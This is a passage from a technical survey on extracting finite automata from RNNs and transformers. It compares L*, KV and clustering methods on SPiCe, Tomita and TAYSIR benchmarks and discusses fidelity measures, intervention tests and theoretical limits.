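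These scores need a known DFA, but if an extracted automaton takes its place, they measure how faithful that automaton is to the network. Suppose an automaton extracted from a network that has learned grammar 4 merges states A and B. The prefixes 1 and 10 then lead to the same automaton state, but the suffix 00 distinguishes them, since the network accepts 100 and rejects 1000. The pair therefore fails the compression test. Distinction errors reveal the opposite fault, in which the automaton separates prefixes that the network treats alike. The prefixes have to be new, because L* has already used such distinguishing suffixes to separate the ones in its table.

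Compression and distinction scores need to be reported together, since a network that gives the same predictions after every prefix has perfect compression but no distinction recall. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports a milder case on the taxi data, where training a network to predict several symbols at once improved compression precision but slightly reduced distinction precision.

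*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares two prefixes by the neurons they activate. It divides the number of neurons active after both prefixes by the number active after at least one. If 40 neurons are active after both and 10 after only one, the ratio is 0.8. This ratio is the compression score for prefixes that lead to the same state, and 1 minus the ratio is the distinction score for prefixes that lead to different states. The method needs no threshold on suffix probabilities, but prefixes that activate the same neurons may still lead to different behaviour.

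### What a failed compression test means

A network can encode the correct state after both prefixes and still fail the compression test. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the taxi network trained on random walks in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They tested 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, and 94 failed. But in all 146 pairs, they could read the correct intersection from the network's internal vectors after both routes.

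Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of the complete ride. They kept the prefixes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the suffixes. Compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network's internal position at the end of the prefixes remained correct in 99.8% of cases. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, signals for other intersections interfere, and the network makes illegal turns.

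This changes the diagnosis but not the fidelity score. The network does treat the two routes differently later on, so an automaton that merges them will be wrong about some continuations. But splitting the state may not be the right remedy, because the error arises later in the ride. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which uses the same taxi tests to compare training methods, similarly chose its test pairs to keep trouble with planning long routes from looking like an inconsistent map.

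### Changing an internal state

An automaton can match a network's outputs even if the network computes them in a different way. Being able to read the automaton's state from the network's vectors does not show that the network works like the automaton, because the network may not use that information. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess networks, the board position that a simple classifier reads from the internal vectors has no causal role in predicting the next move.

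Intervention tests replace one of the network's hidden vectors with another and observe the result. If both vectors correspond to the same automaton state, the network's later behaviour should stay the same. If the replacement corresponds to a different state, the network should behave as the automaton does from that state.

Beckmann and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on the taxi network. They represented each intersection by the average of the network's vectors there, minus the overall average. In the first test, the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the vector for its intersection and added the vector for another intersection, from which a different move leads to the destination. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections.

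The second test came close to checking a DFA's transition table directly. They inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a legal move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

### The Markovian Circuit Tracing tests

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) combined tests of transitions and interventions in a setting where the correct answers are known. The training data came from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. Such a model moves randomly between hidden states and emits one symbol from each. The transition probabilities were the same at all three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, most symbols clearly indicated the current state, while at the hard level all four states emitted similar symbols.

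For each level, X trained five small transformers with different random seeds. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit). The extraction then followed these steps:

1. Record the network's internal vectors on a calibration set and group them with k-means into four clusters.
2. Match the clusters to the true states, using the labels of the calibration set.
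3. Freeze the clusters and count the transitions between them on new sequences.
4. Compare each row of the resulting transition matrix with the true one by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

Two interventions followed. In a donor swap, X replaced one vector with a vector from another sequence and measured how far the network's prediction moved, also by KL divergence. If the clusters are real states, a donor from the same cluster should change little and a donor from another cluster should change a lot. The table gives the averages:

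| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Effect of a donor from the same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Effect of a donor from another cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |

The other intervention, state forcing, replaced the vector with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the network's prediction with the true symbol distribution for that state. At the easy level, the divergence fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the correct cluster and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. At the medium level, it fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the correct cluster and rose slightly to 0.394 with a wrong one. At the hard level, the correct and wrong clusters gave almost the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

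The most useful control is the untrained network. At the easy level, its clusters recovered the transitions about as well as the trained network's, because the current symbol reveals much about the state. A good transition matrix is therefore no evidence that training created the states. Training clearly helped only at the medium level. Researchers who extract automata by clustering could also apply their method to an untrained copy of the network.

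X also tested whether the next cluster depends only on the current one, as it must in an automaton. At the easy level, knowing the current cluster improved the prediction of the next by 0.104 nats, and knowing the previous cluster as well added only 0.011. At the hard level, even knowing the current cluster barely helped.

The failure at the hard level is evidence against the clusters but not against weighted automata, so the network may still have a finite description. When symbols give little information about the state, the best predictor keeps a probability for each of the four states, and these probabilities vary continuously. Four clusters cannot represent them, but a WFA with four states can, since it carries a weight on each state.

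The tests are also easier than real extraction. X gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true labels to name the clusters. The transformers had only two layers, and the interventions changed one layer at one position. The untrained control for transitions was unplanned, and X added it after completing the main experiment.

### What to report

Differences in measures and test strings make many published fidelity scores hard to compare. The following details would let a reader judge a score and repeat the test:

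| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Where the strings come from, their lengths, and whether the extraction or the choice of settings used any of them |
| Sample size | The number of independent strings, the number of disagreements, and the 95% upper limit |
| Fidelity by length and class | Agreement for each combination, along with the score of an automaton that always gives the same answer |
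| Number of states | The count before and after minimisation, and the number of transitions or non-zero weights |
| Variation across seeds | Results for several trained networks, and for repeated extractions from the same network |
| Time | Extraction time, hardware, number of queries, and whether the algorithm finished or reached a limit |

The number of states is a better measure of simplicity than memory use. In the TAYSIR contest, memory use decided the ranking on six tasks where the leading entries had almost no errors. But even a program that always returned the same value needed about 120 megabytes, and this overhead changed with the software library versions, so the ranking depended partly on which versions were used.

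Random seeds affect both training and extraction. Retraining a network with a different seed can change its behaviour, and extraction methods that use k-means or random sampling can produce different automata from the same network. Reporting only the best run hides both kinds of variation.

For an imaginary network trained on grammar 4, a result in this form might read: "We tested the DFA on 6,000 new strings of 50 symbols, half of which the network accepts. It disagreed with the network on none of the accepted strings (upper limit 0.1%) and two of the rejected ones (upper limit 0.2%). The minimised DFA has 9 states. Across five trained networks, the DFAs had 4 to 31 states and disagreed on at most 1.2% of strings in either class. Extraction took 20 to 95 seconds on one processor, and four of the five runs finished before the time limit."

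## What the head-to-head comparisons found

Direct comparisons of L* and clustering have produced conflicting results. Clustering did better on ten SPiCe data sets in 2021 and on imperfectly trained networks in 2024, while programs based on L* won the TAYSIR contest of 2023 by a wide margin. Most of the conflict is explained by differences in what the comparisons measured, which networks they used and how carefully the experimenters set up each method.

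### Ten SPiCe data sets

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared their clustering method with weighted L*. They trained one LSTM on each of ten SPiCe data sets, extracted automata with both methods, and tested the automata on a held-out 5% of the data. Agreement here is the share of predictions for which the automaton and the network choose the same symbol. The table also shows two variants of clustering. Both use pairs of consecutive clusters as states, to preserve context, but the second clusters the network's output probabilities instead of its hidden states.

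| Data set | Symbols | Weighted L* | Clustering | Clustering with pairs | Pairs, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| SPiCe 3 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| SPiCe 7 | 20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
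| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| SPiCe 10 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Average | 22 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Average time | | 427 s | 54 s | 342 s | 553 s |

Plain clustering beat weighted L* on nine of the ten data sets and took about an eighth of the time. Using pairs improved agreement on all ten. Most of the extra time for pairs was spent on SPiCe 10, which took 2,481 seconds, while the other nine averaged 104. Alphabet size only partly explains the low scores of weighted L*. SPiCe 1, 7 and 10 all have 20 symbols, but its agreement was 0.86 on SPiCe 1, which is synthetic, 0.28 on SPiCe 7 and 0.35 on SPiCe 10.

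Weighted L* ranked the symbols better than plain clustering on some data sets, with an NDCG of 0.97 against 0.70 on SPiCe 1 and 0.96 against 0.75 on SPiCe 2. It was slightly ahead on three others, but its average was lower (0.73 against 0.79). Each method tends to do well on the measure closest to what it builds. Weighted L* is designed to keep every next-symbol probability within a tolerance of the network's, which roughly preserves the order of the symbols but can change which one ranks first. If the network gives two symbols probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, an automaton that gives them 0.22 and 0.23 is within the usual tolerance of 0.1 on both but predicts the wrong symbol. The clustering method labels its states using only the network's first choices, so it is better suited to matching those choices than to ranking the symbols.

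The methods nearly tied on easier data. Zhang and colleagues also tested them on three artificial languages with two to five symbols. Both methods agreed perfectly with the network on two of the languages. On the third, weighted L* reached 0.76 agreement and clustering reached 0.81.

The comparison has several limits. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method and ran weighted L* only with its default settings, which can stop it far too early, as Weiss and colleagues had found on SPiCe 1. Each data set also had only one network, so nobody knows how much the scores would change with another random seed.

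More importantly, plain clustering uses the network's hidden states, whereas weighted L* uses only its outputs. When Zhang and colleagues clustered the outputs instead, without pairs, average agreement fell from 0.75 to 0.62, barely above the 0.59 of weighted L*, and weighted L* won on five of the ten data sets. Clustering the outputs with pairs beat weighted L* on eight data sets but was slower on average. So most of plain clustering's lead came from access to the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between clustering hidden states and clustering outputs, but their test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, although both sets come from the same networks.

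### 3,600 small networks

In 2024, Dave and colleagues studied how much the extracted DFA changes when the network is retrained with a different random seed. They trained 18 sets of 200 networks, 3,600 in total, all with at most 40 hidden units. Each set covered every combination of four types (LSTMs, GRUs, second-order RNNs and multiplicative-integration RNNs), five sizes and ten seeds. They trained two sets on each of the seven Tomita grammars, one fully and one only until validation accuracy passed 85%, and one set on each of four languages of balanced brackets, with 2, 3, 6 and 8 kinds of bracket.

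On the fully trained Tomita networks, the two methods extracted DFAs that were about equally accurate but very different in size. Clustering usually produced DFAs with fewer than ten states, while L* produced DFAs with more than 200 for some networks trained on grammar 5, whose correct DFA has four. On the partly trained networks, L* failed to extract a valid DFA from LSTMs and GRUs for grammars 3 and 7, and its results for grammars 5 and 6 varied widely.

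Clustering was also more accurate than L* on balanced brackets, where the DFAs that L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs often did worse than guessing. For GRUs and multiplicative-integration RNNs, the accuracy of L* also varied more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 16 to 22 percentage points, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. For second-order RNNs, the standard deviation was only 0.5 to 3 points with either method.

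### What accuracy against true labels can show

All these accuracies compare the DFA with the true labels of the test strings. Dave and colleagues do not report how often a DFA agrees with the network it came from, but the accuracies put limits on it. Let e_N be the share of test strings that the network misclassifies, e_A the share that the automaton misclassifies, and D the share on which the two disagree. Then

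|e_N − e_A| ≤ D ≤ e_N + e_A

The upper limit holds because the two can disagree only on a string that one of them gets wrong. The lower limit holds because, if one makes more errors than the other, at least the extra errors must fall on strings the other gets right.

None of the partly trained networks was more than 90% accurate, so a DFA with perfect accuracy would disagree with its network on at least 10% of the strings, and a perfect copy of the network would be at most 90% accurate. Clustering's better scores therefore show that it recovered the language more reliably, but they are no evidence that it described the networks better, and it may have described them worse. Dave and colleagues write that L* requires a network with 100% accuracy, but this is true only if the goal is to recover the language.

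On balanced brackets, by contrast, L* did fail to match the networks. LSTMs and GRUs came close to 100% accuracy on these languages, so a DFA that is often wrong must often disagree with them. If a network is wrong on 2% of the strings and its DFA on 50%, they disagree on at least 48%. Dave and colleagues observed that the result depends heavily on the first counterexamples, especially for brackets.

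The large DFAs for grammar 5 probably reflect the networks rather than a fault in L*, because L* separates two states only after the network has classified two strings differently. Some of the variation across seeds also comes from the networks. On grammar 6, the standard deviation of the networks' own accuracy across ten seeds was 0 for second-order RNNs, 15.81 points for LSTMs, 23.85 for GRUs and 26.35 for multiplicative-integration RNNs. A standard deviation of 15.81 would result if one network scored 50% and nine scored 100%, or the reverse, and 26.35 would result if five scored 50% and five scored 100%. Some networks therefore probably learned nothing, and a faithful extraction method should give very different DFAs for networks that differ this much. Repeating the extraction on a single network would have isolated the method's own instability.

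The comparison also favoured clustering. For each network, Dave and colleagues extracted five DFAs with increasing numbers of clusters and kept the one most accurate on the validation set. They ran L* only once, following the procedure of Weiss and colleagues. But L* also produces a DFA for each equivalence query, so they could have chosen the most accurate of these in the same way.

### The TAYSIR contest

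Eyraud and colleagues scored entries in the TAYSIR contest by comparing them with the networks' outputs, so the scores measure fidelity. The organisers trained more than 10,000 networks and chose 11 for the track on accepting and rejecting strings. The table shows error rates for two teams that used queries and for the organisers' sample program, which clusters hidden states with k-means.

| Task | Training data | Muškardin and colleagues | Mayr and colleagues | k-means program |
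|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | regular language | 7.5% | 8.4% | 44.8% |
| 1.2 | regular language | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1.3 | regular language | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1.4 | regular language | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | regular language | 0 | 0 | 52.1% |
| 1.6 | regular language | 0.002% | 0.001% | 49.8% |
| 1.7 | regular language | 0 | 0 | no result |
| 1.8 | proteins | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 1.9 | context-free grammar | 0.7% | 3.1% | 92.7% |
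| 1.10 | context-free grammar | 1.5% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| 1.11 | proteins | 0.8% | 2.2% | 71.0% |

Both teams solved tasks 1.2 to 1.7, and the automata were small. Mayr and colleagues' automata had between 2 and 10 states, and each took less than three minutes to extract.

The gap between queries and clustering is misleading, however, because the organisers had excluded every network on which the k-means program performed at ceiling. They do not say how many networks this removed.

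The program was also a poor example of clustering. Some of its error rates suggest that it gave the same answer to every string. On task 1.8, its error rate was the same as that of Mayr and colleagues, who submitted a program that always rejects. On task 1.11, its error rate and another team's added up to exactly 1.

The published pseudo-code contains a possible cause. It starts the network at the centre of a cluster and feeds it a symbol. If the network then accepts, the pseudo-code marks the starting cluster as accepting, when it should mark the cluster the network has moved to. In the two-state automaton for parity, each state has a transition to the accepting state, so a program that followed the pseudo-code would mark both states as accepting and accept every string.

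Clustering was also harder on the networks in tasks 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. These networks read each string in both directions, so a hidden state that stores only what the network has read from the left is not enough to determine the verdict. This does not affect queries. Reading in both directions cannot fully explain the k-means program's poor results, because the program did just as badly on tasks 1.3 and 1.5, whose networks read in one direction.

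### How the winning team extracted its automata

Muškardin and colleagues used L* and a related algorithm, KV, which Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani published in 1994. KV replaces the observation table with a decision tree. Each branching point holds a suffix, and each leaf is a state. To find the state for a string, KV appends the root's suffix to the string and has the network classify the result. It follows the branch for that classification and repeats this with the next suffix until it reaches a leaf.

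KV adds one state per counterexample, so it needs more counterexamples than L* and depends more on a good search for them. The team relied on guided testing and also tried the organisers' validation strings. The user can stop KV at any size, which is useful when no DFA can match the network completely.

The choice of algorithm within the L* family made a large difference on tasks 1.9 to 1.11. The winners stopped KV after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds, so their automata had at most about that many states. Mayr and colleagues ran L* for 18 to 21 hours on each network and made 3 to 5 million membership queries. Their automata had 16,000 to 34,000 states and two to four times the winners' error rate. On task 1.11, L* had not finished its first table after 21 hours, so they built an automaton from the incomplete table.

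In the second track, where the networks returned probabilities, the winners came first on nine of the ten tasks. They sorted the network's outputs on the validation strings, divided them into 10 to 200 equal groups, and represented each group by its average. L* or KV could then learn an automaton whose states are each labelled with one of these averages instead of "accept" or "reject". The sample program for this track used spectral learning, so the results are not evidence for or against clustering.

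### The tasks that nobody solved

No team made progress on task 1.8, where the network is a GRU that separates enzymes from other proteins with 73% accuracy. Going by the published error rates, the winners' automaton disagreed with the network on 1,560 of 4,774 test strings, compared with 1,561 for a program that rejects every string. Muškardin and colleagues found no meaningful structure in this network. When Mayr and colleagues let their learner run longer, its automaton became larger and less accurate.

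Low accuracy alone does not make a network hard to copy. The winners closely copied the LSTM in task 1.11, which was even less accurate on the same kind of data.

The results on Task 1.1 are more puzzling. The network had learned a regular language over four symbols and was 99.8% accurate. The winners' DFA had 7,708 states and still classified 7.5% of the test strings differently from the network, while a 200-state DFA differed on about 12%. Mayr and colleagues needed 11.8 million queries to extract a DFA with about 38,000 states and an error rate of 8.4%.

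If the organisers measured the network's accuracy on the strings they used for scoring, the limits above imply that the correct DFA for the language would have disagreed with the network on only 0.2% of them. Both teams would then have missed a much better automaton, possibly because their learners queried many strings that the network misclassifies, and each mistake led to more states.

### When L* removes errors and when it copies them

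Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied how such mistakes affect learning. They added errors to a known DFA's answers, used the result as the teacher, and checked whether the learned DFA was closer to the original than the teacher was. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments in a journal version with the same title.

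The original DFAs were random, with 20 to 60 states and 3 to 20 symbols. The learner was KV with PAC tests, using ε = δ = 0.005 and at most 250 rounds, and the test strings had 99 symbols on average. The researchers added errors in several ways, including these two:

- **Random errors:** the teacher gives the wrong answer for each string with a fixed probability. The answer for a given string never changes, so asking again does not help.
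- **Counter errors:** each symbol adds a fixed number to a counter, which can be negative. The teacher accepts every string that the original DFA accepts, and also every string that leaves the counter at zero or below.

The table shows the average share of strings that the teacher and the learned DFA classify differently from the original:

| Type of error | Teacher | Learned DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 12.6% |
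| Random | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Random | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| Random | 0.15% | 0.027% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Counter | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| Counter | 0.14% | 0.21% |
| Counter | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% |

The learner removes random errors if they affect less than about 0.25% of strings, and amplifies them if they are more common. It never removes counter errors, even extremely rare ones, and the learned DFA is usually closer to the faulty teacher than to the original.

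Amplification probably happens because one wrong answer can misdirect a transition that many strings use. In a DFA with 40 states and ten symbols, a random string of 99 symbols has about a 22% chance of using any given one of the 400 transitions, if it visits all states equally often. When random errors are rare, a misdirected transition causes far more disagreements than the errors themselves, so the PAC test soon finds a counterexample and the learner can repair the transition. If errors are common, the learner picks up new mistakes faster than it repairs old ones.

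Ye and colleagues offer a more general, structural explanation. If the teacher flips each answer with probability p (below one half), the chance that its answers match a given language on n strings is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The infinitely many possible programs can be numbered, so the chance that any of them reproduces all the teacher's answers is also zero. Random errors therefore contain no pattern for the learner to find. A counter, by contrast, is a simple program, and a DFA can approximate it more closely with more states.

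The size of the learned DFA also depends on the error rate. In a separate test with random errors, the DFAs averaged 183 states at an error rate of 1% and 67 at 0.1%. Ye and colleagues then saved the hypothesis every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that was nearly equivalent to the final hypothesis. This reduced the average at 0.1% to 45 states, with about the same accuracy, but hardly changed the average at 1%.

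String length also matters. At an error rate of 0.1%, the learned DFA had about a tenth of the teacher's error when strings averaged 99 or 199 symbols, but about half of it when they averaged 9 or 999.

Ye and colleagues did not test neural networks in these experiments and leave that to future work. But a network's errors probably resemble those from the counter more than random flips. The network applies the same function at every step, so if it handles one hidden state wrongly, it makes the same mistake on every string that leads there. L* should then reproduce the errors. Ye and colleagues count this as a failure because they want to recover the original DFA, but it is a success for anyone who wants to find the network's mistakes.

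### Comparisons since 2025

Slimi and colleagues tested their lattice automata on networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars. The automata had one to four states, the same sizes as the correct DFAs, not counting dead states, and agreed with the networks on all test strings. These figures replace those in the workshop version because the researchers found errors in their code for merging, minimisation and training.

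The experiment included a comparison with state merging but not with L*, so it does not show which family is better. It would also be hard to show a difference on these grammars, because state merging was already almost perfect on them in 2022.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) uses a more realistic task, in which a GRU reads the record of an AI agent's actions and warns when the agent is likely to fail. The extracted DFAs kept more than 90% of the GRU's score at predicting failures, but the two often raised different alerts. Depending on the benchmark and how far ahead they predicted, the DFAs reproduced 71% to 98% of the GRU's alerts. On three benchmarks, 64% to 88% of the DFAs' alerts were also raised by the GRU, and on a fourth only 37% to 76% were.

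### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict between the 2023 and 2024 results is explained by how the DFAs were scored: TAYSIR compared them with the network's outputs, and Dave and colleagues compared them with the labels. When an error in the network sends a few hidden states in a cluster to the wrong next cluster, majority voting discards those transitions, so the DFA matches the labels better but the network less well. If L* receives a counterexample that depends on one of these transitions, it adds a state, which makes the DFA larger and more faithful to the network.

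Whether this difference matters depends on how well the network has learned the language. In networks that have learned it well, the hidden states of equivalent strings can merge, as van Rossem and Saxe found for parity. Clustering then makes few mistakes, L* has few network errors to reproduce, and the methods tie, as they did for accuracy on most of the fully trained Tomita networks. Marzouk warned in 2020 that the way researchers train their networks biases every comparison of extraction methods.

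The SPiCe results depend more on the source of the test strings. Clustering counted its transitions on training data from the same source as the test data, whereas weighted L* also had to query combinations of state and symbol that hardly affect the score. Zhang and colleagues did not test the methods on unusual strings, which might have favoured weighted L*.

Each comparison also gave one side better conditions. Zhang and colleagues developed the clustering method and left weighted L* at its default settings. Dave and colleagues selected the best of several clusterings. In the TAYSIR contest, the teams had two months to improve their entries and could submit up to 20 a day, while the k-means program was only an example.

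Dave and colleagues could easily resolve part of the disagreement, because they already have thousands of networks, the DFAs from both methods and the test strings. Running each DFA and its network on the same strings and counting how often their outputs differ would show which method's DFAs match imperfect networks more closely.

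## Extracting automata from transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. Instead, an attention layer keeps two vectors for every symbol so far, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. At position n, it computes a third vector, the query qₙ, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query:

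hₙ = Σ vᵢ e^(qₙ·kᵢ) / Σ e^(qₙ·kᵢ)

Both sums run from i = 1 to n, so the record that the layer consults grows with every symbol.

Membership queries work as before, because a single run still shows how the network classifies a string. L* can therefore learn from a transformer if random or guided tests supply the counterexamples.

Clustering is harder for transformers because it is unclear which vectors to group. The obvious choice, the vector at the last position, determines only the current output, whereas an RNN's hidden state determines how the RNN treats every continuation. A transformer's later outputs also depend on the keys and values from earlier positions, which may differ between two strings with the same last vector. A program also can't start from the centre of a cluster and feed in a symbol, because a transformer has no function that updates a single vector. The program has to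 run the transformer on a longer string instead.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) constructs transformers that reproduce an automaton's run on strings of a given length, using a stack of layers instead of one state update per symbol.

### Learning Moore machines with L*

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the method of Weiss and colleagues, which checks each hypothesis from L* against a partition of the hidden states. The adapted method partitions the vectors from which the transformer computes its output in a single final step.

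A Moore machine is a DFA whose states can carry any label, not just "accept" or "reject". It therefore suits the different tasks on which researchers train transformers, such as naming the automaton's current state, accepting or rejecting the string, or listing the symbols that may come next. For two symbols and an end marker, such a list has 2³ = 8 possible values, each of which can serve as a label. To learn a Moore machine, L* only needs to store labels in its table instead of 0s and 1s.

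The transformers had one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 16 numbers. Adriaensen and Maene trained three of them on each language, using 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. The table shows results for identifying the current state, measured on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings. In the "squares" languages, 0 and 1 move a marker left or right along a row, and a move off the end has no effect.

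| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with the transformer | Runs that found the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that start with 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |
| Only 1s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Two squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Three squares | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
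| Parity | 0.46 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 |

Every run that finished took at most 0.3 seconds. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. The parity results show that it can also find the correct machine when the transformer has not learned the language, which would mislead someone who saw only the machine. The parity transformers were correct for only about 17 symbols on average, and at length 100 they did no better than guessing. Two of the three extractions still returned the correct parity machine within a quarter of a second, because the comparison ended before it reached a string that exposed the failure.

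The method was more informative about transformers trained only on strings that belong to the language. The training data then contain no examples of the dead state, because such strings never enter it. After training on strings of 1s, the transformers scored 0% on the mixed test strings. The extracted machines were the correct machine without its dead state, and they agreed with the transformers on every measured position. The errors therefore came from the transformers, not the extraction.

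Sequence accuracy, a common score, may not reveal this fault. It counts a string as accepted if the network labels every symbol valid when it arrives and the end marker valid at the end. One symbol labeled invalid is enough to reject the string, so later predictions don't affect the score, and a transformer can score perfectly without having learned the dead state.

### Training an RNN as a stand-in

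In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) extracted automata indirectly from BERT and two of its variants, which process a whole string at once and classify it from the vector of a special marker at the start. They trained an RNN to give the same classifications as the transformer and to end each string with a hidden state close to that vector. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the RNN.

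The table shows some of the results for BERT, with vectors of 32 numbers. "Mod 3" is the language of binary numbers divisible by three.

| Language | Transformer and true labels | Transformer and RNN | Transformer and DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tomita 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Tomita 3 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Tomita 5 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
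| Tomita 6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Mod 3 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Parity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The extracted DFA matched the language exactly when the transformer had learned it perfectly. For Tomita 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, the extraction produced exactly the correct DFA.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compare the last column with 0.5, the score for guessing. They balanced the data by true label, but a transformer that has not learned the language may accept far more strings than it rejects, or far fewer. If it accepts 76% of the strings, a DFA that accepts every string also scores 0.76.

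The parity row is even stranger because, if all three figures come from the same strings, the DFA must disagree with the RNN on about half of them, even though L* learned the DFA from that RNN. So the DFA's near-perfect agreement with the transformer can't come from each step copying the previous model accurately. Perhaps the transformer and the DFA both give almost every string the same label.

For languages that the transformer had not fully learned, the DFAs had around 30 states, whereas the correct ones usually have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the rule. But L* queried the RNN, so each extra state reflects a distinction that the RNN makes and the transformer may not. Adriaensen and Maene raise a similar objection, that the DFA follows the RNN's internal states and not the transformer's. They also consider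 the RNN stand-in unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must already simulate the automaton's state.

### From attention to a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues also turn the transformer into an RNN, but with a formula instead of training. Their proof covers a single attention layer that reads from left to right. It relies on the fact that updating a weighted average with a new item requires only the average and total weight so far.

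Suppose the weights e^(q·k) for three symbols are 1, 3 and 4, and their values are 2, 6 and 1. After two symbols, the total weight is 4 and the average is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5. The third symbol raises the total to 8 and changes the average to (4 × 5 + 4 × 1)/8 = 3, which is what the attention formula gives for all three at once. The RNN stores the average and the logarithm of the total weight, so for values with d coordinates its state has d + 1 numbers, however long the string is.

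The attention weights, however, depend on the query, which comes from the last symbol. When another symbol arrives, the query changes and the old totals can't be reused. The construction therefore computes attention at one chosen position, and the next position requires a new pass through the string. A single layer without position information could avoid this by keeping separate totals for every symbol that could come last, which requires d + 1 numbers per symbol in the alphabet. This doesn't work in a deeper transformer, because the query depends on the whole context.

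The second step applies spectral learning to the RNN. It builds a Hankel matrix with a row and a column for every string of up to θ symbols and reduces it to r independent directions, which become the states of the WFA. If r equals the rank of the matrix, the theorem guarantees that the WFA agrees exactly with the RNN on all strings of up to θ symbols. With a smaller r, the error on each of these strings is at most C·η, where η measures what the reduction discards. C is a polynomial in θ, r and the alphabet size, but the paper does not specify it, so the bound cannot be evaluated numerically. Strings longer than θ add an error of up to twice their total probability.

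The rank can be as high as the number of strings, so the automaton can grow exponentially with θ. With two symbols, there are 2,047 strings of length up to 10 and about 2.1 million of length up to 20, so the matrix grows from 4.2 million cells to 4.4 trillion.

Agarwal and colleagues call this growth "the computational barrier" and say it kept them from testing the method on real transformers. They argue that any method that captures a transformer's output distribution over a realistic vocabulary will face the same trade-off, but they prove this only for their own construction. They suggest it may be possible to get around the trade-off by estimating the automaton without building the full matrix or by exploiting regularities in how transformers attend.

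### Transformers that are much smaller than their automata

For some transformers, even the smallest equivalent automaton is enormous, so a better extraction method would not help. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin prove this in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) for transformers with hard attention, where each position attends to exactly one other position. They construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number N, while the smallest equivalent DFA grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^N). The value of 2^(2^N) is about 4.3 billion at N = 5 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at N = 6.

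These transformers check whether a string correctly records a long computation with about 2^N memory cells, each labelled with a binary number. Attention can look up a cell by its label, but a DFA has to store the contents of all the cells as it reads. The proof uses the length of the shortest accepted string, which is also doubly exponential in N. If a DFA with n states accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer than n symbols, because a longer run visits some state twice and can be shortened by removing the loop. The DFA must therefore have more states than the shortest accepted string has symbols.

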